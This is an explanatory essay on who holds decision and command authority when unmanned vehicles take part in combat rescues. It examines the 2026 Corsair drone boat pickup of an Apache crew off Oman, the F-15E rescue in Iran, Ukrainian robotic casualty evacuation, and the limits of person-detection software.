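# Human Judgement and Command Authority over Unmanned Systems in Combat Rescue and Other Missions

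## What does a commander decide, and what does "in the loop" mean?

An unmanned system is a vehicle with no one aboard, together with its sensors, software, data links and remote operators. Armed forces and coast guards use such systems in the air, on land, on the sea and under it, mostly for observation. They have also been used mostly for observation in combat search and rescue, which means finding and recovering people cut off in hostile territory or waters. *Combat search and rescue by drone* (Altieri, 2023) describes how the American Pioneer, Predator and Global Hawk aircraft of the late 1990s and early 2000s supported rescues only as airborne sensors. Two decades later, an Air Force drone pilot told Altieri that this was still true of most military drones used in rescues. Crewed aircraft had to make the pickup. In June 2026, an unmanned US Navy boat picked up two Army helicopter pilots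 from the sea off Oman.

Once unmanned vehicles can fetch people as well as film them, the question is who should run the mission. One view is that human commanders should continue to coordinate the forces and make the main decisions, however capable the machines become. This is less simple than it sounds, because a rescue involves many decisions, divided among several people, and the usual phrase for human control, "in the loop", does not specify which decisions it covers.

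### The vehicles and their sensors

The National Academies' *Leveraging Unmanned Systems for Coast Guard Missions* (2020) distinguishes the unmanned vehicle from the unmanned system. The vehicle is the boat or aircraft. The system also includes the control station, data processing, launch and recovery gear, and communications links, so it can take many people to run.

The vehicles' sensors depend on where they work. Aircraft mainly carry cameras. The ScanEagle, a small drone that contractors fly for the Coast Guard, uses a video system for daylight searches and a thermal camera, which detects heat, at night. Unmanned boats typically combine cameras with radar. Underwater vehicles map the seabed with sonar because light and radio waves travel poorly in water. Ground vehicles use cameras and laser rangefinders, largely to avoid obstacles. All of these instruments detect physical signs such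 as heat, echoes and shapes, which don't by themselves identify a pilot who needs help.

### Autonomous in navigation, directed in purpose

The committee distinguishes three kinds of control. Under remote control, a person steers the vehicle. An automated vehicle follows programmed instructions, such as a set course and speed, and an operator decides anything they do not cover. An autonomous vehicle can work out several courses of action and select one, within objectives that people have set. The committee concedes that real systems mix all three kinds, which are hard to separate. Autonomy in this sense is a system's ability to choose and carry out actions for a task assigned by a person, without human input at each step.

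The boat in the Oman rescue was a Corsair. Its maker, Saronic, describes it as 24 feet long and able to carry 1,000 pounds over 1,000 nautical miles, according to MarineLink's *US Navy Drone Rescues Apache Helicopter Crew* (2026). Its top speed is 35 knots. If another crew were in the water 30 nautical miles away, such a boat would take a little over fifty minutes to reach them at full speed. An operator ashore might steer it the whole way by radio link. Or the operator might enter waypoints for an autopilot to follow, and take over when a fishing boat crosses the route. Or the operator might enter only the destination, and leave the software to compare routes, pick one and replan around the fishing boat.

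The navigation is very different in these three cases, but the purpose is the same. In each, someone decided to attempt a rescue, to send this boat, and to accept the risk of losing it or drawing enemy attention to the swimmers. Even the boat with the most advanced software had no part in those decisions, because its autonomy was limited to navigation.

Suppose next that there are eight people in the water, weighing well over 1,000 pounds in wet flying gear. Software can work out from the head count and the payload limit that they need more than one trip, and it can estimate how long a second would take. The commander has to decide who goes first, perhaps the injured, the youngest, or the officer who knows the war plans. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-50, Personnel Recovery* (2015), the doctrine that governs rescues involving more than one US service, commanders should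 be ready to find more rescue capacity or set priorities among the categories of people awaiting recovery. Setting those priorities requires judgement, meaning the weighing of aims, risks and values that the available data do not settle.

Robin Murphy, the Texas A&M University roboticist who wrote *Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems and HADR*, co-chaired a 2012 study of autonomy by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon. The board thought that people misread autonomy as independent thought and action. It preferred "self-governing", meaning that the machine acts within the bounds its programmers built in. It also recommended that the Pentagon stop trying to rank systems by "levels of autonomy", and thought it better to ask which mental tasks in a mission should go to a person and which to a computer.

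Murphy's own example is the civilian response to the 2021 collapse of an apartment tower in Surfside, Florida, where drone squads from several agencies made about 600 flights. The flights served four purposes, and only the mapping flights were autonomous. Even then, people had to process the images by hand. Murphy says "flying was the easy part" and that it was hard to turn the data into something rescuers could quickly share. The National Academies committee distinguishes autonomy "in motion", which controls the vehicle, from autonomy "at rest", which is software that analyses data or advises on decisions. Surfside had some autonomy in motion but apparently little at rest. A force could also have the reverse, with a crewed helicopter flying to wherever an analysis program recommends.

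### The commander and the operator

A commander is the officer who has legal authority to direct forces on a mission and answers for the result. An operator steers or supervises an unmanned vehicle, usually on a commander's orders. One person can do both jobs. The Defense Science Board's scheme, as Murphy presents it, has three scopes of control: the vehicle, the section (a small group of vehicles or people) and the mission. The pilot and sensor operator work at the vehicle level, on tasks such as navigating and pointing the sensors. The mission commander works at the mission level with an executive officer, intelligence analysts and support staff, and has to assess the whole situation and plan for it. The board expected that as the individual parts became more autonomous, the critical problems would move to the relations between these roles. It listed "gaps between responsibility and authority"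 among the consequences of unmanned systems.

The Oman rescue had this division of labour. DefenseScoop's *Autonomous maritime drone rescues Apache pilots after crash* (2026) cites a military spokesman who named Task Force 59, the Navy's unmanned-systems unit in the region, as the boat's operator. Forces News' *How US Navy sea drone unit rescued Apache crew* reports that two higher commands led the rescue and the task force supported them.

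A person is "in the loop" when they must approve each action, and "on the loop" when they watch and can intervene. People are "out of the loop" when no one can intervene in time. The terms are most familiar from debates about autonomous weapons, where the action at issue is firing. A rescue involves several actions and decisions, including the launch, the route, the approach, the identification, the pickup, and possibly a decision to turn back. A person may be in the loop for some of these but not others.

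A remotely steered boat has a person in the loop, who controls every turn of the rudder. But that person may not have chosen the mission or accepted its risk, and may not have been able to refuse. Someone observing only the control station could not tell who made those decisions.

In the converse case, a person is in the loop for the whole flight but not for the decision to send it. Altieri quotes a naval officer, Lieutenant Commander Matthew Hall, who imagines a wounded marine pressing a locator button on a vest. A drone waiting at the aid station launches within three seconds, without anyone approving the launch. One can add to Hall's example a medic who takes the controls once the drone is airborne and flies it by hand the rest of the way.

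There may be no commander making a decision at the moment of launch. Somebody earlier put the drone there and ruled that a button press would be enough to launch it. This is delegation in advance, in which a commander permits a machine, before an action and within stated limits, to act without further approval. The human decision comes earlier, when the commander knows less about the particular case but has more time to think.

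### Two kinds of authority

Commanders hold two powers that are easily confused. Decision authority is the recognised right to choose among courses of action, such as launching, changing or calling off a mission. Coordination authority, in its plain sense, is the recognised right to assign tasks, areas and timings among several units. In American doctrine, the Joint Chiefs use the similar term "coordinating authority" for a weaker power, which lets an officer require other commanders to consult but not compel them to agree.

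A commander can be responsible for a mission without having authority over the forces it needs. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-50, Personnel Recovery* (2025) gives the 1991 Gulf War as a cautionary example. The war plan made the air commander responsible for rescue across the whole theatre, but the Air Force's helicopters belonged to the special operations command, which kept the authority to launch them. That command had little ability to search and could not order the air commander's planes to search for it.

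### What happens in a rescue

Personnel recovery is the military term for getting people back, whether from peaceful or hostile surroundings. *Combat Search and Rescue in Highly Contested Environments* (National Academies, 2018) describes combat search and rescue as the specialised part of this work, recovering people from hostile environments where the rescuers are typically under threat too. An isolated person is someone separated from their unit who must survive or evade capture until help comes. NATO planners rewrote their doctrine, *AJP-3.7*, to centre on the isolated person, regardless of the capabilities used in the recovery. Under that approach, an uncrewed boat is one more means of recovery.

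The Joint Chiefs divide a rescue into five tasks, and the Air Force kept the same five in 2025.

- Report. The task begins when someone recognises that a person may be isolated, and ends when the right headquarters know. The trigger can be a sighting, a missed radio call or a sensor. A personal locator beacon can set the system moving within five minutes, but the Joint Chiefs caution that it only raises an alert. An enemy may be holding it.
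- Locate. Searchers find the person and authenticate them, which means confirming who they are. Commanders do not normally commit recovery forces before this.
- Support. Friendly forces talk to the isolated person, protect them, drop supplies and keep their spirits up. Other staff look after the family.
- Recover. Rescuers take the person into friendly hands.
- Reintegrate. Medical staff and debriefers help the person back to duty and ordinary life. (The 2015 joint text starts this task at the first report, the newer Air Force text at the handover after pickup. Nothing much hangs on it.)

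Until recently unmanned aircraft did nearly all their rescue work in the locating and supporting. The Oman boat did part of the recovering.

Several people and offices divide the authority. A joint personnel recovery center plans and coordinates rescues across the services, but the Air Force says such centres "have no command authority". They make recommendations to commanders, who give the orders. The commander of the Air Force units in a theatre usually keeps the authority to launch their rescue forces, but may delegate it to a coordination cell or to the rescue units themselves to save time.

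Two commanders in turn control the rescue near the isolated person. The first is the on-scene commander, who is whoever can start organising help at once, often the downed pilot's wingman. The rescue mission commander, an officer specifically appointed to control the recovery and protect the isolated person, takes over on arrival. Higher headquarters typically grants the rescue mission commander execution authority, which the Air Force defines as the authority to make "the command decision to commit" rescue forces within an acceptable level of risk.

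Unmanned aircraft make even these definitions a little awkward. The Joint Chiefs define the on-scene commander as an individual in the immediate vicinity, while the Air Force allows it to be the pilot of any aircraft in the vicinity. A drone can be overhead while its pilot is on another continent. The Air Force wording seems to let that pilot take the role and the joint wording seems not to, though the drafters of both probably didn't have this case in mind.

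The Joint Chiefs offer a sample flow chart for deciding whether to launch a rescue. It starts with whether anyone has located the isolated person, moves to whether the threat is low, medium or high and whether the available forces can neutralise it, and ends in "launch" or "no-go". Staff can fill in much of the chart in advance, and the Joint Chiefs recommend it partly because it helps commanders set launch criteria and delegate them. Delegating in advance is therefore already ordinary practice among humans, even when no machine is involved.

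The accompanying guidance on risk is looser. Recovery operations "should not normally" risk isolating more people, interfere with higher-priority missions or lose the initiative in the wider fight. The word "normally" leaves the exceptions to a commander. When the information falls short of the commander's criteria, the mission goes on hold, but the Air Force never closes a mission because of risk.

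### The case for command authority, and two objections

The argument for keeping human commanders in charge of such missions consists of four claims.

1. Sensor reports need interpretation. A warm shape on a screen is some way short of a living, identified person whom a rescuer can reach, and someone has to cover the distance.
2. Mixed forces need one coordinator. When crewed helicopters, drones and unmanned boats from different units converge on one patch of sea, a single authority should assign the tasks, areas and timings.
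3. Weighing the risks takes judgement. Data can inform the question of how much danger to rescuers, or to other missions, one person's recovery is worth. They do not answer it.
4. Someone must answer for the result, and that person needs the power to decide.

A reader may accept some of these claims and reject others. Interpreting a sensor report requires a skilled analyst, but that analyst need not be a commander. The second claim, that there should be a single coordinator, does not rule out using software in that role. Only the claims about judgement and about answering for the result directly concern decision authority.

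There are two objections to relying on human approval. First, people supervise machines badly. They are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and their attention fades when little happens for hours. If supervision usually goes this way, human approval may add little more than a signature. Second, people are too slow. A request has to reach the commander, who has to read it, understand it and reply, and that takes too long when a missile is incoming or a swimmer is drifting away. Sometimes there is no working link to carry the request. These problems are separate, since better training might improve supervision without reducing the delay, and a commander with plenty of time can still approve a bad recommendation.

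## What did people decide in the first rescues by unmanned vehicles?

The helicopter that came down off Oman in June 2026 was a US Army Apache attack helicopter with a crew of two. It was patrolling near the Strait of Hormuz during a shaky ceasefire in the US-Iran war, which had begun on 28 February. Both aviators survived. Their pickup by the Corsair was the first publicly known rescue by an unmanned vessel, according to BBC News' *What we know about US sea drone used in helicopter crew rescue* (2026). AFP's *Drone rescue highlights US Navy's autonomous push* notes that Ukrainian forces had already used unmanned vehicles on land to bring wounded soldiers back from the front.

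Much of the coverage called the boat autonomous. If it had run the rescue by itself, the mission would be a counterexample to the argument for human command, so this section examines the mission one decision at a time.

### The rescue off Oman

US Central Command (CENTCOM), the headquarters over American forces in the Middle East, published only a few sentences about the rescue. CENTCOM's *U.S. Army Crew Safely Rescued After Helicopter Lost at Sea* (2026) credits US Naval Forces Central Command and the Army's 82nd Airborne Division with leading the effort. Most of the other details come from CENTCOM's spokesman, Captain Tim Hawkins. Air Force assets and elements of the 82nd Airborne helped with the search, according to Al-Monitor's *US military strikes Iran after Apache helicopter downed off Oman* (2026). The boat picked up the two aviators and carried them to another point on the water,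 where a helicopter hoisted them up.

Reporters disagreed about when this happened. CENTCOM's release gives the time of the rescue as 7:33 p.m. in Washington, which is 3:33 a.m. off Oman. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. says it has begun strikes against Iran* (2026) also puts the pickup at 3:30 a.m., two hours after the crash. But Martinez (2026), in *Unmanned drone boat rescues 2 US crew members after helicopter downed*, gives 7:33 p.m. as the time of the crash. Nextgov's *In apparent first, Navy drone boat rescues helicopter crew downed at sea* puts the crash at about 7:30 and the boat's arrival roughly two hours later. PBS and MarineLink also put the crash at 3 or 3:30 a.m. local time. So the pickup came either at about 3:30 or some time after five. The sun rises there soon after five in June, so people were looking for the two crew members in the water either at night or around dawn.

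The cause of the crash is unsettled too. President Trump wrote the next day that Iran had shot the helicopter down, and American forces struck Iranian targets that evening. In Axios' *Trump vows response after Iran downs U.S. helicopter* (2026), a US official said that an Iranian drone had hit the Apache, but that investigators had not determined whether this was intentional. Iran's foreign minister spoke of accidents and crossfire. Nextgov reported that the Army had been looking into a transmission fault in some Apaches, but did not link the fault to this crash.

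The people planning the rescue probably knew less than this. It mattered to them whether the drone had been aimed at the helicopter, because that would suggest that someone may aim the next one at the rescuers, whereas a stray drone leaves the area about as dangerous as before.

### The Corsair and Task Force 59

The Navy did not acquire the Corsair as a rescue boat. Saronic's pictures mostly show it fitted out for surveillance, with a camera turret and a navigation radar on a mast-like frame, according to TWZ's *This Is The Corsair Drone Boat That Plucked The Downed Apache Crew*. Bryan Clark, a naval drone specialist at the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told BBC News that the boat also has a sensor that detects radio signals, and that its flat deck can probably hold three or four people. The Corsair runs on diesel, and Saronic concluded from a January test that it could loiter at sea for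 more than 50 days, which makes it more likely that one will be nearby when an aircraft goes down.

The Navy signed a $392 million contract for Corsairs in 2025. Stacie Pettyjohn of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told BBC News that the Navy had about 50. Martinez cites a market researcher's estimate of $1.2 million per boat.

Task Force 59 was set up in 2021 and works from Bahrain under the US Fifth Fleet. Forces News reports that it has tested and operated more than 23 unmanned systems. It also tests artificial intelligence. It began fielding Corsairs in the region only in late March, about ten weeks before the crash. According to TWZ, Hawkins told the Wall Street Journal that the force had practised such rescues in exercises, "but not quite necessarily like this".

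Nextgov also reports that the task force's exercises have mostly relied on drones that contractors own and operate. This may not apply to the Corsairs. If it does, the person steering a Corsair toward the aviators could have been a civilian employee with no military authority.

### Five decisions and a sixth

In this mission, people had to start the rescue, choose the boat, steer it, pick a transfer point and commit a helicopter. The reports cover the choice and steering of the boat much better than the other steps.

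CENTCOM names the two commands that led the effort but doesn't say which had the final word or which officer ordered it. Commanders may delegate the launch, so perhaps a fairly junior officer started this rescue under standing orders. Two hours is short enough to make that plausible, but it is also long enough for an officer to have phoned superiors for approval.

Hawkins attributed the choice of boat to "proximity and capability factors", and told the Wall Street Journal about using the best asset that was closest and quickest. The Special Operations Association of America's *Unmanned Boat Retrieves Apache Pilots Downed by Iranian Drone* gives a different account. In it, Alex Plitsas, a director of the association and a CNN analyst, says that the boat went in "after it was determined" that using manned aircraft at the crash site would have been too dangerous. He does not say who determined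 this or how he knows.

Both accounts could be true, but they describe different kinds of choice. In Hawkins's account, a helicopter would have gone if it had been closer. In Plitsas's, it would have stayed away even then, because someone had decided how much danger to a helicopter crew was too much. Software that ranks vehicles by arrival time might have picked the same boat, but the limit on acceptable danger would have to be set separately.

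The evidence suggests that a person steered the boat. AFP reports that officials told US media an operator was piloting it remotely. Clark and Pettyjohn both thought manual control likely, and Clark imagined someone using a joystick to make sure the boat reached the exact spot. The two experts were guessing and AFP's report is second-hand, but they agree. An operator could still have let the autopilot handle most of the trip and taken the joystick for the last few hundred metres, where a 24-foot boat can run over a swimmer.

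By contrast, *AI-Enabled Drone Boat Rescues Downed US Pilots Near Oman* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, says the boat "autonomously" located and rescued the pilots. The OECD marks the text as AI-generated. DefenseScoop wrote that an autonomous vessel was used "to locate and retrieve" the aircrew. The word "autonomous" probably came from the boat's product category. Saronic sells the Corsair as an "autonomous surface vessel" and says it can carry out a mission with "minimal human interaction", but that describes what the boat can do, not what it did in this rescue. When DefenseScoop asked about the rescue, Saronic's spokesperson said only that the military had acknowledged using a Corsair. If the boat had found the men by itself, the company would have had every reason to mention it.

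It is harder to say who found the aviators. Martinez and The Philadelphia Inquirer both say the boat located them. Clark assumed that the operator sent it to a known position, which would fit with the Air Force and Army helping to search. The aircraft may have narrowed down the area before the boat's cameras found them. TWZ thinks the Corsair's ability to spot and track objects automatically would have helped, which is reasonable, but no official has described this happening.

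Little has been reported about the transfer point. Hawkins at first said the boat had taken the pair to shore, then changed this to another location on the water, and The Philadelphia Inquirer notes that he did not elaborate. No report gives the location's distance from the crash or the reason for choosing it. If Plitsas is right about the danger at the site, the obvious purpose was to move the aviators to water where a helicopter could hover more safely.

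The decision to send the helicopter came next, and it probably put more rescuers at risk than any other that night. A helicopter has to hold still while it hoists people, and an Apache had gone down in the same region only hours before. Nearly all the attention went to the unmanned boat, which put no crew at risk, and less is public about the helicopter decision than about any of the others. The reports identify neither the helicopter's unit nor the officer who sent it.

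The two aviators in the water had to decide that the boat was friendly before climbing aboard, which Martinez said they were able to do themselves. Iran had also used drone boats during the war, against ships trying to pass the strait, so a fast, unmanned boat approaching in the dark could have been an enemy weapon. Someone may have told the aviators by radio that it was coming, but CENTCOM's release doesn't mention this.

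### The F-15E crew in Iran

Two months earlier, American forces had recovered another crew of two from inside Iran by more traditional means. Far more information is available about who decided what in that rescue. Much of it comes from the decision-makers, who spoke at a White House press conference on 6 April. Altman and Newdick (2026), in *Everything We Now Know About The Operation To Rescue The F-15E WSO*, tell readers to treat this account as the government's narrative.

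Iranian fire brought down an F-15E, a two-seat fighter-bomber, in the early hours of 3 April. Its pilot and its weapon systems officer, who operates sensors and weapons from the back seat, ejected and landed miles apart. *Trump, Hegseth, Caine laud successful rescue of downed Airmen in Iran* (Olay, 2026), from the Pentagon's news service, reports that the region's joint personnel recovery center declared that there were isolated people. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that once staff had confirmed active rescue beacons, the operation began at the direction of Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and by order of the president.

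Trump described the order as a gamble. DefenseScoop's *U.S. deployed ‘armada’ with more than 150 aircraft to recover downed aviator* (2026) quotes him as saying, "We could have ended up with 100 dead, as opposed to one or two." By his account, some professional officers preferred not to go, while Caine and Hegseth urged him to go ahead. He had an obvious interest in telling the story this way, since it makes his decision look brave. Still, if he is even roughly right, experienced people with much the same information came to opposite conclusions. They disagreed about how many lives to risk to save two, and a better map or a more accurate threat estimate would not necessarily have settled that.

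The pilot's rescue took seven hours in daylight and involved 21 aircraft. Attack jets, drones and other aircraft fought Iranian forces at close range to keep them away from the pickup. Iranian fire hit the A-10 attack jet whose pilot was doing most of the talking to the downed man. The A-10 pilot flew on to another country, judged that the jet could not land, and ejected there. Iranian forces also hit the second rescue helicopter several times. Caine said its crew had minor injuries, though Trump claimed there had been no casualties of any kind.

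The second rescue was much bigger. Magazine stories often say the whole operation involved 155 aircraft and took 48 hours. Official accounts support both figures, but the 155 aircraft were for the second mission only. Olay and the U.S. Department of War's *Leaders Praise Troops Who Rescued Downed Airmen in Iran* (2026) both attribute that number to Trump. Their "just under 48 hours" covers both recoveries, counted from when the mission began. Altman and Newdick get about 50 hours by counting from the shootdown. AFP's *'Incredibly dangerous'* (2026) reports that Trump gave a total of more than 170 aircraft and some 200 troops for the two missions, which is consistent with 21 aircraft in the first and 155 in the second.

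Even so, the total of 155 aircraft is a poor measure of what it takes to lift one man off a mountain, because only 13 were rescue aircraft. The total also included 64 fighters, 48 refuelling tankers and four bombers. Many of the non-rescue aircraft were there for deception. Aircraft circled seven different places so that the thousands of Iranians hunting for the officer would look in the wrong ones.

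Officials lower in the chain of command made the detailed choices. According to CBS News, as summarised by Altman and Newdick, the Pentagon prepared at least four plans and Hegseth picked one that used two MC-130 transport planes. Intelligence suggested that the Iranians expected helicopters, and low cloud also made a helicopter rescue harder. Planners had considered landing zones 17 and 10 miles from the officer and chose the closer one, on farmland. The transports would carry small, disassembled helicopters. Crews would need about 15 minutes to assemble them, then seven to fly to the ridge and seven to fly back.

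The rescuers reached the officer, but their transports could not take off. Trump blamed wet, sandy ground. A US official quoted by RTÉ, which carried the Reuters account, blamed a mechanical failure. Some of the roughly 100 special operations troops were stuck in Iran. Joint doctrine warns that a recovery should not normally risk isolating more people, and this one had come close to doing so on a large scale. Commanders ordered in more aircraft to take the group out in waves. They had both transports blown up because removing the sensitive equipment would, by Trump's estimate, have taken another four hours on the ground. They also destroyed the small helicopters, which the replacement aircraft could not carry out.

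According to CBS News, the rescue also halted other planned operations, which the doctrine says recoveries should not normally do either. A commander who treated that guidance as a fixed rule would have had grounds to refuse at several points, and the two airmen might well have been captured or killed.

Unmanned aircraft played a large part in the weapon systems officer's rescue, but they carried nobody. MQ-9 Reapers, large armed drones that crews fly remotely, guarded him while he hid. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-15E Aviator Missing in Iran Rescued by US Forces* reports that they struck "military-aged males believed to be a threat" who came within three kilometres of him. Somebody had to judge that people visible mainly as figures on a screen were a threat, and then decide to kill them, which were more serious decisions than any the Corsair's operator made with a joystick. If the three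 kilometres was a set limit, somebody had chosen that too, presumably before the first man crossed it.

The two rescues are hard to compare. One cheap boat picked up the Apache crew in two hours, while the earlier rescue took many aircraft two days. But the Apache crew were together in the sea, near a friendly coast and fit enough to climb aboard, whereas the weapon systems officer was bleeding on a mountain deep in Iran with a bounty on his head. Stars and Stripes (2026) concludes that a robot has limited value to a badly injured person when no medic comes with it, and that some rescues need a substantial force to secure the ground.

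### Evacuating the wounded in Ukraine

Armies in Ukraine have a stronger reason to use unmanned vehicles for rescue, because Russian drones watch the front so persistently that a stretcher party is in great danger as soon as it moves. Ukrainian forces therefore developed armoured ground robots to evacuate the wounded. Stars and Stripes reports that some of these robots survived mine blasts and drone attacks and still got the soldiers to safety.

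The newspaper does not report who sends the vehicles, who steers them or how a casualty gets aboard. These details matter more here than they did off Oman. A vehicle without a crew or a mechanical arm cannot pick up an unconscious man. Either the casualty crawls in, or a comrade leaves cover to load him, in which case stretcher-bearers avoid most of the journey but not its first few metres. Whoever sends the vehicle has to know which will happen, and may also have to choose between a wounded soldier who can climb in now and a more seriously wounded one who cannot.

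By October 2026, drones had apparently begun to evacuate wounded soldiers by air. *Aerial Drones Appear To Be Picking Up Wounded Off The Battlefield* (Newdick, 2026) describes footage of a heavy-lift hexacopter, a drone with six rotors, carrying a wounded soldier out of what Ukraine calls a drone-saturated kill zone. This would be a world first, but Newdick says only that it appears to have happened. In May, the US Army had flown a drone with a test dummy strapped to it during an exercise in Europe. Using a dummy could not show whether a wounded soldier would be able to fasten the straps or stay conscious in the air.

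The sender also has to weigh a different risk when a drone carries the wounded soldier. If a ground robot breaks down, its passenger is still behind armour, but if a drone fails or an enemy drone hits it, he falls. The flight may be much quicker, which could easily make it the better choice for someone who is bleeding to death. But the sender is risking another person's life, and a badly wounded soldier may be unable to consent. Unless a medic is already in the trench, the sender must also decide without advice from one at the patient's side.

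### Was the boat only a tool?

A sceptic may argue that the Corsair raises no new question about command just because nobody was aboard. On this view, it was a remotely steered lifeboat: people sent it, and a person probably steered it. The sceptic may compare it to a rescue winch, which is also a machine but raises no concerns about its authority.

This account of the rescue off Oman is mostly right. No reliable evidence suggests that software made any of the main decisions, although several of the people who made them are still anonymous. Because software was not allowed to make those decisions, the rescue is weak evidence about autonomous machines. It shows neither that software can command a rescue nor that it would have failed at this one.

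Unlike a winch, the boat changed the decisions around it. By Plitsas's account, a commander without a boat would have had to send a crew into danger or leave two people in the sea for longer. The Corsair removed that dilemma at the crash site and left a milder version of it at the transfer point. Commanders accept losses among unmanned vehicles that they would not accept among crews. Al-Monitor reported that by June Iran had shot down between 24 and 30 Reapers, roughly a fifth of the Pentagon's fleet. With boats available, commanders will probably approve rescues they would once have put on hold. Most of those decisions will be good, but the people being rescued still have to ride in the boat, and a rescue that headquarters approves easily may still be hard on them.

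The boat also shifted some decisions to different people. On a rescue helicopter, a trained rescuer can examine the survivors, decide who goes up first and notice that someone should not be moved without a brace. Off Oman, the aviators were alone at the pickup, so these decisions fell to them. CDR Salamander notes at the end of *The Accidental CSAR Opportunity* that this crew were in a condition to board on their own. If a pilot had been unconscious in the water, the operator could have watched through the camera and moved the boat, but could not have pulled the pilot aboard.

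Other decisions would be made earlier, during planning. CDR Salamander, a naval commentator, wants a string of such boats stationed across the western Pacific to collect aircrew in a war with China. He concedes that nobody yet knows how long they could stay on station, what changes would make them better rescue craft, or how pilots who cannot get home would know where to ditch. Planners would have to settle those questions months before the first crash, and their choices could leave an airman far from the nearest boat.

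In July, CENTCOM sent three Corsairs into the port at Bandar Abbas, an Iranian naval base, as one-way attack boats. They hit a submarine and ship maintenance facility in what CENTCOM called American forces' first use of sea drones in combat (Small Wars Journal, 2026). The sceptic can fairly cite this as support, because the same type of boat had saved two people in June, and the difference lay in what people ordered it to do.

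Using the Corsair boats as weapons made them less suitable for rescues in the same waters. An Iranian gunner who now sees one approaching cannot tell from the shore whether it is carrying explosives or going to fetch a pilot, and so has good reason to fire at it. Using the boats this way may well have been worth it, but only someone responsible for both kinds of mission was in a position to weigh one against the other.

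## How does a sensor report become grounds for a rescue?

The published reports do not explain how searchers found the two Apache aviators off Oman. The searchers had to confirm that marks on a screen were the crew and establish their position. Usually, software detects a shape, classifies it as a person, a boat or a log, and works out its position. Reports from other sensors then strengthen or weaken that finding. Someone authenticates the isolated person, and staff give the commander the result. An enemy who wants to lure the rescuers or waste their time can interfere at any of these steps.

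### Detection

A detector is a program that scores each patch of an image for how closely it resembles a target, such as a person. Engineers choose a threshold, and every patch that scores above it becomes an alert. Recall is the share of people in the images whom the detector flags. Lowering the threshold raises recall but produces more false alarms, such as alerts on rocks or waves.

A detector can raise more false alarms than planned when it is used in a new place. In *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints*, Venkat and Anjali (2026) trained YOLO11n, a standard compact detector, on photographs from mountain search exercises and set its threshold to allow 0.5 false alarms per image. When tested at 15 new locations, it found 45% of the people and raised 0.87 false alarms per image. In an earlier run, its false-alarm rate was more than three times the target.

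They also filmed people at their own site. From 117 metres up, a person in red walking on bright gravel was among the detector's top 16 candidates in up to 92% of frames. A person in ordinary clothes who lay in the open, sat by a tree or stayed partly under the branches was among the top 16 in at most 7.5% of frames. With a bright vest, that rose to as much as 100% from 90 metres. The clips cover one site on two afternoons, so the percentages may not hold elsewhere. But a pilot hiding from enemy patrols will probably keep still and wear dull clothing, which is about the worst case for the rescuers' detection software.

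Results at sea are no better. *Event-Based Person Detection for Maritime UAV Search* (Ning and Vandewalle, 2026) tested three detectors on drone video of people overboard, using five recordings excluded from training. The detectors found between 32% and 38% of the people. Two of them worked on ordinary frames. Blurring those frames to imitate the longer exposure a camera needs in dim light reduced the share of people they found to 22% and 30%, and between half and two-thirds of their alerts were wrong. The third detector held up better under blur, but it used simulated data from an event camera, which records changes in brightness instead of whole pictures. Nobody has yet repeated the comparison with a real event camera over the sea.

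Darkness impairs detection more than blur does. In *AegisBench*, a study by two high-school students, Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026) darkened daylight search photographs to the level of a dim dusk, and all three of their detectors found nobody. In 300 real night photographs, the detectors found 2 of 759 people. Heavy rain reduced the same detectors' recall by at most 11% on one set of images. The students point out that when the software misses everyone in an image, its output is the same as for an empty image, so the operator gets no warning.

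The Apache crew were in the water at night or around dawn, when a colour camera with such a detector might have been useless. For this reason, search aircraft also carry thermal cameras, and *4th Workshop on Maritime Computer Vision (MaCVi)* (2026) recommends thermal imaging as a complement on unmanned boats. Thermal imaging helps, but in Venkat and Anjali's tests on thermal drone images, the standard detector still missed almost half the people.

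People contribute at this step mostly by rejecting bad alerts. *Open Problems in Computer Vision for Wilderness SAR* (Manzini and Murphy, 2023) describes the search for Patricia Wu-Murad, a hiker who went missing in Japan and had not been found when the paper appeared. The detector used had done about as well as any on a standard test, with a recall of 84%. Two versions of it flagged 1,522 and 1,377 of 18,759 images from the search. People looked at every flagged image and passed four to the search teams. The detector had often mistaken rocks and branches for people, and it had routinely missed members of the search party. Reviewers cannot correct that second kind of error when the software never shows them the image.

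An enemy can exploit both kinds of error. A dummy in a flight suit with a heat source inside would trigger the detector and quite possibly fool the reviewer too. The dummy does not have to be very convincing if the aim is only to occupy a drone for an hour.

### Classification and location

Ning and Vandewalle's detectors sort objects into five classes: person, boat, surfboard, wood and lifebuoy. The "person" class includes people on boats and boards as well as people in the water, so an alert does not distinguish a drowning pilot from a surfer. An operator can usually tell them apart after watching the video for ten seconds. Engineers could add finer classes, but in combat it matters most whether someone needs help and whose side they are on, and an enemy soldier in a captured flight suit looks like a pilot to both the software and the operator.

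Schaffner (2016), in *On the Automation of Intelligence, Sensing, and Reconnaissance Systems*, argues that automation suits sensing tasks with narrow questions and limited data, such as whether there is a vehicle at a certain place, much better than open questions, such as what is going on there. Schaffner also thought that computers could not deal with factors nobody had quantified. That view was common in 2016 and now looks too strong, but the distinction between narrow and open questions has held up better. By that distinction, automation is better suited to detecting a person in a patch of sea than to judging whether that person is the missing pilot and whether it is safe for rescuers to come.

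Software estimates the position mostly by geometry, from the drone's own position and height and the direction of the camera. An error of one degree in that direction moves the estimate by about 50 metres at a range of three kilometres, and by more if the camera is looking at a shallow angle. At sea the estimate also goes out of date. In the fifty minutes that a boat like the Corsair in the earlier example needs to arrive, a one-knot current carries the swimmers about a kilometre and a half. Software can forecast the drift, and a person in radio contact with the swimmers can correct the forecast by asking what they see and hear.

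Faked satellite navigation signals are a particular danger because an enemy can use them to shift a drone's estimate of its own position. Every location the drone reports will then be wrong, even though its pictures look normal.

### Fusing a camera alert with a beacon

Sensor fusion combines reports from several sensors into one estimate. The software must first determine whether two reports are about the same object, and then how much each should change the estimate.

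An example with invented numbers shows why a second sensor is worth so much. Suppose a drone surveys 2,000 floating objects, one of which is the survivors' raft. Its detector catches the raft 90% of the time and wrongly flags 1% of everything else. That sounds like a good detector. But 1% of the other 1,999 objects is about 20 false alarms, against an average of 0.9 correct alerts, so the chance that any one alert is right is

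0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 20) ≈ 4%.

Rafts are so rare among floating objects that even a small error rate on the other objects produces many false alerts for each correct one.

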